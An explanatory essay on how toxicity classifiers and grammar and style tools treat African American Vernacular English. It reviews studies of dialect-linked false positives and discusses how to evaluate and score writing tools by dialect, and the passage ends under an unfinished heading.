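# Reporting errors by dialect in grammar and style tools: what the AAVE gap in toxicity classifiers teaches

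## AAVE, writing tools and reporting errors by group: the background

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English that many African Americans speak. It also appears in writing, most visibly on social media and in song lyrics. Its grammar differs from that of standard English, the variety that US schools teach and editors expect. Writing tools are programs that suggest or make changes to a person's text. They include spelling and grammar checkers, autocorrect, style advice and AI systems that rewrite whole messages, and they generally use standard English as their model.

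Toxicity classifiers, which score text as offensive or abusive, flag harmless AAVE more often than harmless standard English. Researchers found this by measuring errors separately for the two dialects. One possible remedy is for makers to measure errors this way routinely and publish the results. It is less clear whether this remedy suits writing tools, since grammar checkers are meant to flag people's grammar.

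### A dialect with rules

Linguists have also called AAVE Black English, Ebonics, African American English and African American Language. Its speakers include people of other backgrounds as well as some, but not all, African Americans. *What is African American Language?*, a guide from ORAAL at the University of Oregon, describes a continuum in which speakers differ in how many of the typical features they use. AAVE also varies by region, though the regional varieties share a core grammar. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAVE, by the linguist Lisa Green, notes that AAVE in southwest Louisiana may share patterns with Louisiana Creole that AAVE speakers elsewhere do not use.

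In December 1996, the school board in Oakland, California, decided to take its students' AAVE into account when teaching them standard English, which set off a national row. The Linguistic Society of America responded in its *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) that AAVE is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", and that labels such as "slang" and "broken English" are incorrect.

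"Rule-governed" means that speakers share limits on what they can say. For example, AAVE speakers can leave out the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to a description, but only in some places. Mojarad and Tang (2026) explain in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that speakers drop present-tense "is" and "are" but keep "was" and "were", and that they drop the verb only where standard English would allow a contraction. Speakers can say "She happy" because "She's happy" is possible, but they keep the final "is" in "I know how happy she is" because standard English doesn't allow a contraction there.

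Habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly, which limits where speakers can use it. Green's chapter gives the example "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which describes where churches usually put them. Speakers reject the same sentence about one particular pool, because a single pool stays where the builders put it and its location is not a repeated event.

| Dialect feature | AAVE example | Standard English equivalent |
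|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | Sue be singing. | Sue usually sings. |
| Absent copula | She happy. | She is happy. |
| Negative concord (several negative words, one negation) | I don't never have no problems. | I don't ever have any problems. |
| Completive "done" | Bruce done left. | Bruce has already left. |

A correction can damage meaning as well as style. Changing "Sue be singing" to "Sue is singing" produces good standard English, but it turns a statement about Sue's habits into one about what she is doing now. Changing "She happy" to "She is happy" keeps the meaning intact.

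The features also differ in who uses them. Negative concord is widespread in both urban and rural vernacular English, and ORAAL treats its use in AAVE as socially no different from its use in other vernacular dialects. A checker that flags it will therefore also flag the writing of many people who have never spoken AAVE.

### How standard English became the norm

Standard English is no more or less grammatical than other dialects. Its authority has a social history, which *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination* (Curzan, Queen and colleagues, 2023) describes in four stages taken from the sociolinguist Einar Haugen. First, one dialect gains ground over the others, usually because its speakers have social standing. Its vocabulary and written style then expand to serve law, science and administration. Next, dictionaries and grammars fix its forms. Finally, schools, the media and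 employers treat command of it as a qualification. In Britain and the United States, the forms became fixed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, first through dictionaries and then through style guides.

Unlike France, the United States has no official academy to rule on usage. A loose network of teachers, editors and usage-guide writers sets the standard instead, and Curzan and colleagues count the grammar checkers in word processors among the means of enforcing it. These authorities disagree on some points, such as whether "different than" is acceptable, so even a tool that aims only at standard English has to choose a version of it.

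The norm affects writers because a reader may take "ain't" as a sign of poor education, whatever the writer's schooling. In its resolution defending AAVE, the Linguistic Society of America also said that learning standard English has benefits and commended Oakland's commitment to teaching it. A person who writes AAVE to friends may well want every trace of it flagged in a job application, which could make it harder to decide which suggestions to count as wrong.

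### What the tools do to a text

Writing tools differ in how much they intrude. Some only underline a word. Others go further and suggest a replacement, but the writer still has to choose it. Microsoft Editor underlines a word or phrase, which the user can select to accept or ignore the suggestion.

A tool that replaces text automatically leaves bad corrections in place unless the writer notices them, whereas a tool that underlines text changes nothing until the writer accepts a suggestion. Phone autocorrect alters words as people type, and Curzan and colleagues mention phones that keep turning the possessive "its" into "it's" even when the typist tries to change it back. The Proofread command in Apple's Writing Tools makes its corrections first, then marks each one with a glowing line and lets the user restore the original.

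Whole-text rewriting is the most intrusive feature. According to Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac*, a user can select a passage and have the software rewrite it in a Friendly, Professional or Concise tone. The rewrite can remove a habitual "be", along with much else. A writer who chose Professional asked for changes but may not have wanted that one.

### How the software arrives at a change

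The oldest method is the hand-written rule. LanguageTool's *development overview*, which teaches volunteers to write rules for that grammar checker, gives the example of a rule that looks for "bed" or "bat" followed by "English" or "attitude", flags the first word and suggests "bad". The rules describe errors and do not define what a correct sentence is. Rule writers can add exceptions (called antipatterns) and can leave a rule off by default if it suits only certain registers.

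For dialect, an advantage of this method is that anyone can inspect the rules. LanguageTool detects double negatives, so it would probably flag "I don't never have no problems". LanguageTool's *What Is a Double Negative?* says that double negatives are common in some English dialects and that users can turn the rule off. Microsoft also relies partly on written rules. Its *New AI tools help writers be more clear, concise and inclusive* describes hiring native speakers and linguists to write the rules that guide its checks of grammar, clarity and conciseness. A native speaker of AAVE and a native speaker of standard English might well write different rules.

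Rules can also misfire less visibly, when the software mislabels parts of speech. Many rules match parts of speech instead of particular words, so the software must first label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Dacon (2022), in *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis*, ran a widely available labelling program on "I aint neva did dat befo", whose spelling reflects AAVE pronunciation. The program labelled "neva" and "befo" as nouns and "dat" as an adjective. Dacon was not testing a grammar checker, but a checker that used labels like those would apply its rules to an incorrect analysis of the sentence.

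Trained correction models do without most of the rules. They learn from pairs of sentences, one with errors and one that a person has corrected, and perform a kind of translation from the first to the second. *Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey of the field by Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023), reports that most of the best systems at the time worked this way, including the one in Google Docs and Gmail. These models learn what to correct from the annotators' changes, without being given a definition of an error. Bryant and colleagues say that these annotations have increasingly come to define the task itself.

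Much of the usual training and test material consists of exam answers and essays by people learning English. When a learner leaves out "is", an annotator puts it back. A model trained on thousands of such corrections would probably also add "is" to "She happy". The survey mentions that a correction can depend on dialect, but its example is "dreamed" against "dreamt", a difference between American and British English, each of which has its own dictionaries that support its usage.

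Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained differently. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across enormous quantities of text, and further training teaches them to follow instructions. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) says this training is why they tend to produce more fluent text than the task requires. When simply told to correct the grammar, they also swap synonyms, polish the style and rephrase clauses that had nothing wrong with them, according to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026). Changing text that was already acceptable is called over-correction.

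A model with that tendency could remove AAVE features even though no one wrote a rule against them, because Standard English wording is far more common in its training text. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that AAVE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text.

### Counting errors, and counting them by group

In this invented example, a grammar checker runs on 200 sentences. Evaluators have already decided that 50 contain an error and 150 do not.

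| | Tool flags the sentence | Tool leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence has an error | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Sentence has no error | 15 (false positives) | 135 (true negatives) |

A false positive is a flag on something correct, and a false negative is an error the tool misses. The false-positive rate is the share of error-free sentences that the tool flags, here 15 out of 150, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 40 out of 55, or 73%. Recall is the share of real errors the tool catches, 40 out of 50, or 80%.

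Precision and recall can differ widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked language models to spot five AAVE features in transcribed conversations. With its reasoning mode off and a basic prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.49. It found nearly every real instance, but about half of the instances it reported were false.

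Now suppose that 135 of the 150 error-free sentences are in standard English and 15 are in AAVE, and that the tool flags 6 of the standard English sentences and 9 of the AAVE ones. The false-positive rate is about 4% for standard English and 60% for AAVE. The overall rate is still 10%, because the AAVE sentences are too few to raise it much. These figures also depend on the evaluators accepting AAVE grammar as correct. If they had judged the nine flagged AAVE sentences by the rules of standard English, they would have counted those flags as successes.

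Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting performance separately for different groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how overall accuracy can hide failure on one group: a system that is right on all 90 cases from one group and wrong on all 10 from another is 90% accurate overall. Barocas and colleagues also note that, outside AI, the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age.

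Reporting errors by group has exposed gaps in AI systems that overall scores had obscured. Barocas and colleagues describe a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems, all of which made far more errors on Black speakers' words than on white speakers'. They also describe the Gender Shades study of three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. Error rates were higher for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so breaking down the results by only gender or only skin tone would have understated the problem. Later work found that publishing the results had pushed the companies to address the gaps.

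A lower average error rate doesn't guarantee that a gap is closing, either. Mojarad and Tang tested speech recognition on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Within a family of models, the larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with an absent copula did not consistently decrease. A maker who tracked only the overall error rate would have missed this.

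In those precedents, the right answer does not depend on the dialect. A speech recogniser should write down the words the person said, and a harmless message is harmless in AAVE or standard English. But a writing tool's flag on "She happy" is correct by the rules of standard English and mistaken by those of AAVE, and the writer may have turned the checker on to be held to standard English. The case for reporting errors by dialect is fairly straightforward for toxicity classifiers, but it is unclear whether it carries over to writing tools.

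## What was found about toxicity classifiers, and how it was measured

Most of the evidence about AAVE and toxicity classifiers goes back to one study of tweets. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) first tested a few phrases on Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. AAVE speakers understand the two sentences to mean the same thing. Anyone can pick a few phrases to make a point, so Sap and colleagues also counted errors across thousands of tweets.

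### Counting the false positives

The tweets came from two datasets that other researchers had built for training classifiers. The offensive-language dataset, from 2017, contains 24,783 of the tweets its creators found by searching Twitter for words in Hatebase, an online database of hate-speech terms. Crowd workers labelled these tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The abusive-language dataset, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets, which crowd workers labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

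Neither dataset records the dialect of a tweet, so Sap and colleagues inferred it with a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor had published in 2016. The model was trained on about 60 million geotagged tweets and census data on who lives in each area. Because some words are more common in tweets from areas with many Black residents and others in tweets from mostly white areas, the model can use a tweet's words to estimate how likely it is to be AAVE or "white-aligned" English. The comparison group was white-aligned English, which is only roughly the same as standard English.

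Before any classifier was trained, crowd workers had labeled AAVE tweets offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. The AAVE estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label and 0.35 with the "abusive" label, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on most of each dataset, ran it on the tweets they had held back, and compared its output with the crowd workers' labels.

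| Dataset | Measure | AAVE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-language | Tweets without the "offensive" label that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive-language | Tweets with a hate speech or "offensive" label that the classifier called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Offensive-language | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Abusive-language | Tweets without the "abusive" label that the classifier called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
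| Abusive-language | Tweets with a hateful, abusive or spam label that the classifier called none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Abusive-language | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The classifiers flagged too much AAVE and too little white-aligned English. In the abusive-language dataset, they classified as normal nearly a third of the white-aligned tweets that crowd workers had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, compared with about one in 24 of the AAVE tweets with those labels.

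### How accuracy hid the gap

On the offensive-language dataset, the classifier was more accurate for AAVE than for white-aligned English, even though it flagged nearly half of the non-offensive AAVE tweets as offensive. This could happen because crowd workers had labeled very few of the AAVE tweets non-offensive.

Few of the AAVE tweets were labeled non-offensive. In a batch of 1,000 AAVE tweets, an accuracy of 94.3% leaves 57 errors. Those errors include every non-offensive tweet that the classifier called offensive, which was 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets. The batch therefore had at most 123 non-offensive tweets and at least 877 labeled offensive. A program that called every AAVE tweet offensive would have been at least about 88% accurate.

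By the same arithmetic, the test set of about 3,700 tweets contained at most 460 or so non-offensive AAVE tweets, and probably far fewer, so the 46.3% is based on a small sample. "Non-offensive" here covers every tweet without the "offensive" label, including those that crowd workers had labelled hate speech. Some of the false positives may therefore have been tweets labelled hate speech, so the 46.3% is not quite the share of harmless AAVE tweets that the classifier flagged.

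Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets, which had no toxicity labels. In a collection of 56 million, the classifier trained on the offensive-language dataset gave AAVE tweets an average 39% probability of being offensive, against 19% for white-aligned tweets. The writers in another collection had stated their race in a survey, so no dialect model was needed. The averages there were 20% for African American writers and 13.5% for white writers. The gap may be narrower because African Americans also write many tweets in standard English.

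### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, including the mistakes in them, so Sap and colleagues tested the labelling too. They had new crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw the likely race of its author. The workers answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone, and the researchers scored those answers as 0, 0.5 and 1.

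For the AAVE tweets, the average rating was 0.55 among workers who saw only the tweet and 0.44 among those who also saw the dialect. The share of outright "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Telling workers the author's likely race also lowered the average to 0.44. The workers also rated whether each tweet offended them personally. Telling them the likely race reduced those ratings from 0.33 to 0.25, but telling them the dialect made no statistically significant difference.

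The instructions named a dialect and told workers that certain words, such as a reclaimed form of the n-word, are harmless in AAVE. Some workers may have just followed that guidance, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. About three-quarters of the workers were white, so the ratings are weak evidence of how AAVE speakers would label the same tweets. Even so, a modest change in the instructions changed many of the labels, so it is hard to treat the original labels as the truth about each tweet.

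*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a later study, also led by Sap, in which annotators filled in a questionnaire that measured racist beliefs. Those who scored higher were more likely to rate AAVE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

### The same pattern in five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose vocabulary was mostly AAVE or mostly white-aligned, according to the Blodgett model.

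Together, the classifiers could assign eleven negative labels, such as sexism, harassment and hate speech. AAVE tweets received nine of these significantly more often than white-aligned tweets did. The classifier trained on the offensive-language dataset labeled 17.3% of AAVE tweets offensive, against 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. The one trained on the abusive-language dataset labeled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive. The gap was much smaller for the classifier trained on a harassment dataset, which flagged 3.2% and 2.3%. White-aligned tweets received only one label significantly more often, racism in one of the datasets, and that classifier hardly ever assigned it to either group.

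These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the percentages are flag rates, which don't show how many flags were wrong. If the AAVE tweets contained more abuse, a perfect classifier would flag more of them too. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword. Among tweets with a reclaimed form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the offensive-language dataset classified 42% of the AAVE tweets and 35% of the white-aligned ones as offensive, but it classified fewer of the AAVE tweets as hate speech, 58% against 65%. Across the five classifiers, most gaps persisted but shrank, and a few reversed, so part of the original difference seems to come from how often each group used particular words.

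Davidson and colleagues trace the problem to both how researchers collect tweets and how annotators label them. Some Hatebase terms are common in AAVE, so searching for them brought a disproportionate amount of AAVE into the offensive-language dataset. Annotators then labelled many of those tweets offensive because of words they contained. Feminist and anti-racism activists served as expert annotators for one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still classified AAVE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

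### Profanity and grammar as triggers

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which parts of AAVE led classifiers to flag tweets. They used the language model BERT to train newer classifiers on the offensive-language and abusive-language datasets, and ran them on 50,000 tweets that the Blodgett model rated at least 90% likely to be AAVE. One classifier labeled 28.5% of the tweets offensive, and the other labeled 19.9% abusive.

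Next, they made a second version of about 6,000 tweets that contained swear words, replacing those words with milder ones of similar meaning.

| Training dataset | Label | With swear words | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-language | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Offensive-language | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive-language | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Abusive-language | Hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

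Harris and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of roughly 20 to 30%. Three of the labels fell by 17 to 32 percentage points, and the fourth, which was already rare, fell by about half a point. In one tweet, they replaced a swear word with "people" and left the rest of the sentence, "don't mean us NO good", unchanged. Both classifiers then labelled the tweet normal, although it still contained negative concord.

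Profanity does not fully explain the labels, because 64% of the reworded tweets were still classified as offensive, more than twice the rate for all 50,000 tweets. Some may still have contained swearing, since in a hand check of 50 reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Others were probably real insults. For example, a mocking remark about a named person was still labeled both offensive and abusive after "butt" replaced "ass". A few hundred tweets received a harsher label with the milder wording.

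To study grammar, Harris and colleagues listed typical AAVE phrases in four categories: auxiliary verbs ("we was"), aspectual markers such as habitual "be" ("they be"), preverbal markers ("ain't") and sentence-level patterns such as negative concord ("can't nobody"). The classifiers labeled between 25.4% and 28.7% of tweets in each category offensive, close to the 28.5% for AAVE tweets overall. If one of these features set off the classifiers, tweets containing it should have had a higher rate than AAVE tweets in general.

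Among AAVE tweets, the listed phrases did not noticeably raise the chance of a flag, but grammar may still have an effect. Every tweet in the comparison was AAVE, so the figures cannot show whether a classifier would treat "they be working" differently from "they usually work". A list of phrases also cannot reliably find an absent copula, because there is no word to search for. Only 138 of the 50,000 tweets matched a phrase from the sentence-level category.

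### How well the finding holds up

In the original study, Sap and colleagues calculated false-positive rates from crowd workers' labels, which their own experiment gives reason to distrust. If a crowd worker called a harmless AAVE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the flag counted as correct, so the reported false-positive rate for AAVE may be too low.

The earlier batch of 1,000 AAVE tweets had 57 false positives among the 123 tweets labeled non-offensive. If 200 of the other 877 tweets were really harmless and the classifier flagged them all, the false-positive rate would be 257 out of 323, or 80%. The change in the gap between the groups would also depend on how many white-aligned tweets were mislabeled.

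The dialect estimates are uncertain too. The Blodgett model relies on vocabulary, and some of the words it associates with AAVE also make a toxicity classifier more likely to flag a tweet. The two measures could therefore rise together because both respond to the same words. To test this, Sap and colleagues left out every tweet containing a given word, recalculated the correlations between AAVE and the toxicity labels, and repeated this for each word. Almost all of the correlations held up, except the one for the "hateful" label in the abusive-language dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained a reclaimed form of the n-word. Because the test left out only one word at a time, it cannot rule out the combined effect of many words.

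These studies also did not use paired text, so people in the two groups may have been writing about different things, and they swore differently. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues used, the reclaimed form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of AAVE tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The choice of tweets can also change the size of the result. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with AAVE at 0.31 in the offensive-language dataset and 0.45 in the abusive-language dataset, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets from the Blodgett collection.

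A larger test does not solve these problems by itself. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the publicly available classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 AAVE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets, sorted by dialect using the Blodgett model's estimates. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAVE and 0.15 for standard English. AAVE also had a higher false-positive rate at every threshold (the score above which a tweet counts as toxic) except the extremes.

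However, Ghimire assumed, as he acknowledges, that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive even if the tweet was abusive. The plot therefore shows flag rates, which Davidson and colleagues had already measured. Some of the tweets were also poor evidence of dialect. One that the model rated 90% likely to be AAVE consisted only of "Smh", a common abbreviation for "shaking my head".

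The paper's most striking result is that the average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher for AAVE than for standard English. But both averages were low, at 0.046 and 0.005 respectively, so a typical tweet in either group would be unlikely to reach a moderator's threshold for that label.

For a teaching tool that accompanies the paper, Ghimire wrote paired sentences such as "I am not bothering anyone" and "I ain't bothering nobody". Pairs like this would have been better test material. With a few hundred plainly harmless pairs, every flag would have been a false positive, and any difference in results between the two versions would have come from the dialect.

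### Tests of newer systems

The studies so far mostly tested classifiers that researchers had trained themselves. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI, using about five million queries sent in 2024. In one collection of short posts, the services flagged between 41% and 77% of the posts that annotators had labelled not hateful.

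These results do not include a false-positive rate for AAVE. Hartmann and colleagues grouped posts by the people they were about, so their figures for Black people cover posts that mention Black people, whatever dialect the author used. In another experiment, they swapped identity terms such as "black" and "white" in otherwise identical sentences. They considered dialect only when two of the researchers sorted 928 false positives by cause. Depending on the service, they attributed 1% to 7% of these errors to dialect. The share of harmless AAVE posts that a service flags could be much higher or lower than that, depending on how much AAVE the test collections contained.

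Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five openly available systems could tell hateful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. Two of the systems were current guard models, which are language models that screen text for harm. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than a native speaker. But the study compared languages and reported no separate result for AAVE.

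They also describe results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021. Four models correctly labeled only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs as harmless, but almost all of those with ordinary swearing. A system can therefore recognize harmless swearing and still misjudge words that some AAVE speakers use affectionately.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) used 20 short messages in standard English, each paired with an AAVE version. Törnberg created the AAVE versions by applying a list of documented features that included habitual "be", the absent copula and negative concord. Nineteen general-purpose language models then judged whether the messages were toxic, using a prompt that didn't mention dialect. Eighteen called the AAVE versions toxic more often than the standard English versions, and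 the average gap across all 19 was about 9 percentage points.

Both versions of the messages had the same content, so a difference in topic cannot explain this gap. Swearing is also an unlikely explanation, since the features Törnberg added were mostly grammatical. Grammar may therefore matter more for these models than the results from Harris and colleagues suggest. It also matters for other judgements. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that negative concord was the strongest trigger when six language models favoured standard English over AAVE.

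Törnberg's test used only 20 messages, and all 19 models judged the same ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. All 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so some of the "toxic" verdicts may have been reasonable. The result is still a sign of unequal treatment, because two versions of one message should get the same verdict. AAVE that a researcher produces from a list of features may also differ from what people write. Törnberg tested general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, not dedicated moderation products. These tests provide recent evidence of a gap in language models, but they don't show how often current moderation services flag harmless AAVE.

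Errors in toxicity classifiers can also affect writing tools indirectly. Developers use automated filters to remove toxic or low-quality text before training a language model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Deas and others that found such filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAVE. If a filter discards a post because it contains "they be working", the model behind a rewriting tool has one fewer example of habitual "be" to learn from.

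### Lessons for testing writing tools

An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the classifier trained on the offensive-language dataset worked better for AAVE. A test of a grammar checker could mislead in the same way if its annotators judged AAVE sentences by the rules of standard English.

The false-positive rate can expose this, but it can mislead if evaluators report nothing else. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can then look like the one it treats most fairly. A system that flags almost nothing in a language will produce few false positives there while missing most of the abuse.

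Evaluators can also test their labels before relying on them, and the annotator experiment is easy to adapt for this. Two groups label the same sentences, but only one group learns which sentences are AAVE. If many labels differ between the groups, the false-positive rate depends heavily on what the annotators knew. Annotators who speak AAVE could then review the disputed sentences, which would help separate real errors from unfamiliar grammar.

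It also helps to find out what triggers a flag. Retraining on better data can reduce a gap, but a smaller repair may be enough if the trigger is a single word. Harris and colleagues changed the vocabulary but not the grammar. For a grammar checker, it would be more useful to change the grammar as well, one feature at a time. If a checker flags "He finna leave", which means "He is about to leave", the cause could be the word "finna" or the missing "is". The evaluator could test "He is finna leave" and "He about to leave" to see which is still flagged. If the problem is "finna", the maker can add it to the checker's dictionary. The missing "is" would be harder to fix, because the same check also catches slips by people who meant to write standard English.

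## Deciding what counts as a wrong suggestion

A toxicity classifier that flags a harmless tweet has made an error, whatever the tweet's dialect. But a grammar checker that flags "he be working" may be doing what its makers built it to do. Evaluators can't say whether it erred until they choose a reference standard, a rule for judging suggestions.

Makers of grammar tools seldom spell out what they count as correct. Hamilton and McMahon compared eight automated writing-feedback programs, including Grammarly, in *The Black-Boxed Ideology of AWE*. All eight checked grammar and largely steered users towards standard edited American English, but their makers explained what they meant by "grammar" briefly or not at all.

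### Three possible reference standards

A suggestion that changes what the writer meant is wrong by any reasonable standard. If it keeps the meaning, evaluators could judge it by edited standard English and count it as right if it replaces a form that standard English doesn't allow with one that it does. They could instead judge by the writer's own variety and count a suggestion as right only if it fixes something that other speakers of that variety would also call a mistake. Or they could judge by the writer's stated aim and count a suggestion as right if it brings the text closer to that aim.

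Suppose an AAVE speaker types "I be working wiht kids on Saturdays" in a text to a friend, a cover letter for a job at an after-school club, and a line of dialogue in a short story. The writer has told the tool to catch only typos in the text message, put the letter into standard English, and keep the character's voice in the story. Each time, the tool suggests "with" for "wiht" and "work" for "be working".

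"With" is right in all three places, whichever standard the evaluators use. The verdict on "work" varies:

| Reference standard | Text to a friend | Cover letter | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Right | Right | Right |
| Writer's own variety | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Writer's stated aim | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Standard English is the easiest standard to apply because dictionaries and style guides already describe it and annotators know it. Using it also shows whether a tool catches things an employer might notice. But a tool could remove the dialect from every line of a novelist's dialogue and still get a perfect score.

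Judging suggestions by the writer's own variety exposes that problem but creates another. A tool that left "be working" in the cover letter would be scored as correct, even though the writer had asked for standard English. Evaluators also have to know which variety is the writer's own, and many people mix AAVE and standard English in one message. For fiction, evaluators would have to go by the character's variety instead. Otherwise, if the story's writer spoke only standard English, "work" would count as a good correction to an AAVE-speaking character's line.

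Judging suggestions by the writer's stated aim gives sensible answers in all three places, but someone has to ask for that aim, because people usually type without telling the software what they want. If the maker instead assumes that everyone wants standard English, the verdicts will be the same as if suggestions were judged by standard English.

Judging flags against the writer's recorded aim can still miss a difference between groups. Suppose two applicants both ask for standard English and each make two typing slips. One grew up with standard English and gets two flags, while the other writes some AAVE and gets twelve. Every flag is correct given the stated aim, so neither applicant has received a false positive, but the second has had a much more discouraging experience. Evaluators who use this standard should also report how many flags each group receives.

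### How researchers score grammar correction

Researchers usually test a grammar correction system by comparing its edits with those of a human annotator, whose corrected version is the reference. Bryant and colleagues give an example in which the system produces "I like to drive the bicycle" and the annotator "I like to ride a bicycle". The system gets credit for "like", which both versions corrected. It missed the change from "drive" to "ride", which counts as a false negative. Its "the" counts as a false positive because the annotator wrote "a".

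These counts give the system's precision and recall, measured against the annotator's edits. A formula then combines the two into one score, F0.5:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The formula favours precision. A system with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with those figures reversed scores 0.44. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* explains that precision gets more weight because researchers consider a wrong change worse than a missed error.

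That preference protects AAVE writers from needless changes only if the reference leaves their dialect features alone. If a standard English reference for the earlier example, "I be working wiht kids on Saturdays", changes both "wiht" and "be working", a tool that makes both edits scores 1. A tool that fixes only the typo has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, and scores 0.83, because the habitual "be" counts as an error it missed. With a reference that keeps "be working", the tool that fixes only the typo scores 1 and the tool that makes both edits scores 0.56.

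Another common measure, GLEU, doesn't need marked edits. It compares the words and short phrases in the system's output with those in the original and the reference. The output gains credit for what it shares with the reference and loses credit for keeping anything from the original that isn't in the reference, so a system can lose credit directly for leaving dialect alone. Suppose the original is "I be working with kids" and the reference is "I work with kids". Counting only single words, a system that changes nothing gets three points for "I", "with" and "kids" but loses two for keeping "be" and "working". Divided by its five words, that gives a score of 0.2, while a system that copies the reference scores 1.

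#### Minimal and fluent edits

Annotators also need to know how much to change. Most datasets use minimal edits, the fewest changes that make a text grammatical, while others use fluent edits, which also make it sound natural. Bryant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a learner's sentence, "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience." The minimal version adds "to" before "explain" and changes "part from" to "parts of". The fluent version also replaces "explain to you" with "tell you about".

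Fluent editing gives annotators more licence to remove AAVE, since what sounds natural depends on the listener. Minimal editing seems safer, and under AAVE grammar "He be working" needs no edit. But for an annotator aiming for standard English, the smallest repair is to replace "be" with "is", which loses the habitual meaning. "He usually works" keeps that meaning but changes more of the sentence, so the instruction to change as little as possible may push annotators towards the worse correction.

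Reference corrections are supposed to preserve the meaning, but Bryant and colleagues describe the goal as preserving the "perceived meaning". An annotator who doesn't know AAVE may perceive "He be working" as a mistaken form of "He is working". The reference would then contain the misreading, and a tool that made the same mistake would score a true positive.

#### Dialect, genre and missing context

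Bryant and colleagues recognise that the right correction can depend on genre and the writer's intent as well as dialect. "I like the ice cream" needs no correction if the writer means a particular dessert. "I sat in the talk" may be fine if the room was so full that other people had to stand. By the same reasoning, "be working" may need changing in a letter but not in a story.

Researchers can rarely judge a suggestion by the writer's aim, because they nearly always score one sentence at a time. An annotator who sees only "I be working with kids on Saturdays" can't tell whether it came from a letter or a story, and has to fall back on a general rule.

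Annotators are more likely to treat unfamiliar grammar as a mistake when the sentences come from language learners. One of the most widely used English test sets, CoNLL-2014, consists of 50 essays on two topics by students in Singapore who needed help with English. Bryant and colleagues also list datasets of writing by native speakers, including website text and posts from Yahoo Answers, but describe none of the English ones as a sample of AAVE. A Czech dataset does include a minority dialect, combining writing by people learning Czech as a second language with writing by Romani children whose first language is an ethnolect of Czech (a variety spoken by an ethnic group). If its annotators corrected both groups to standard Czech, a system trained on the results would learn to treat the children's native grammar as learner errors.

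#### Whether more references would help

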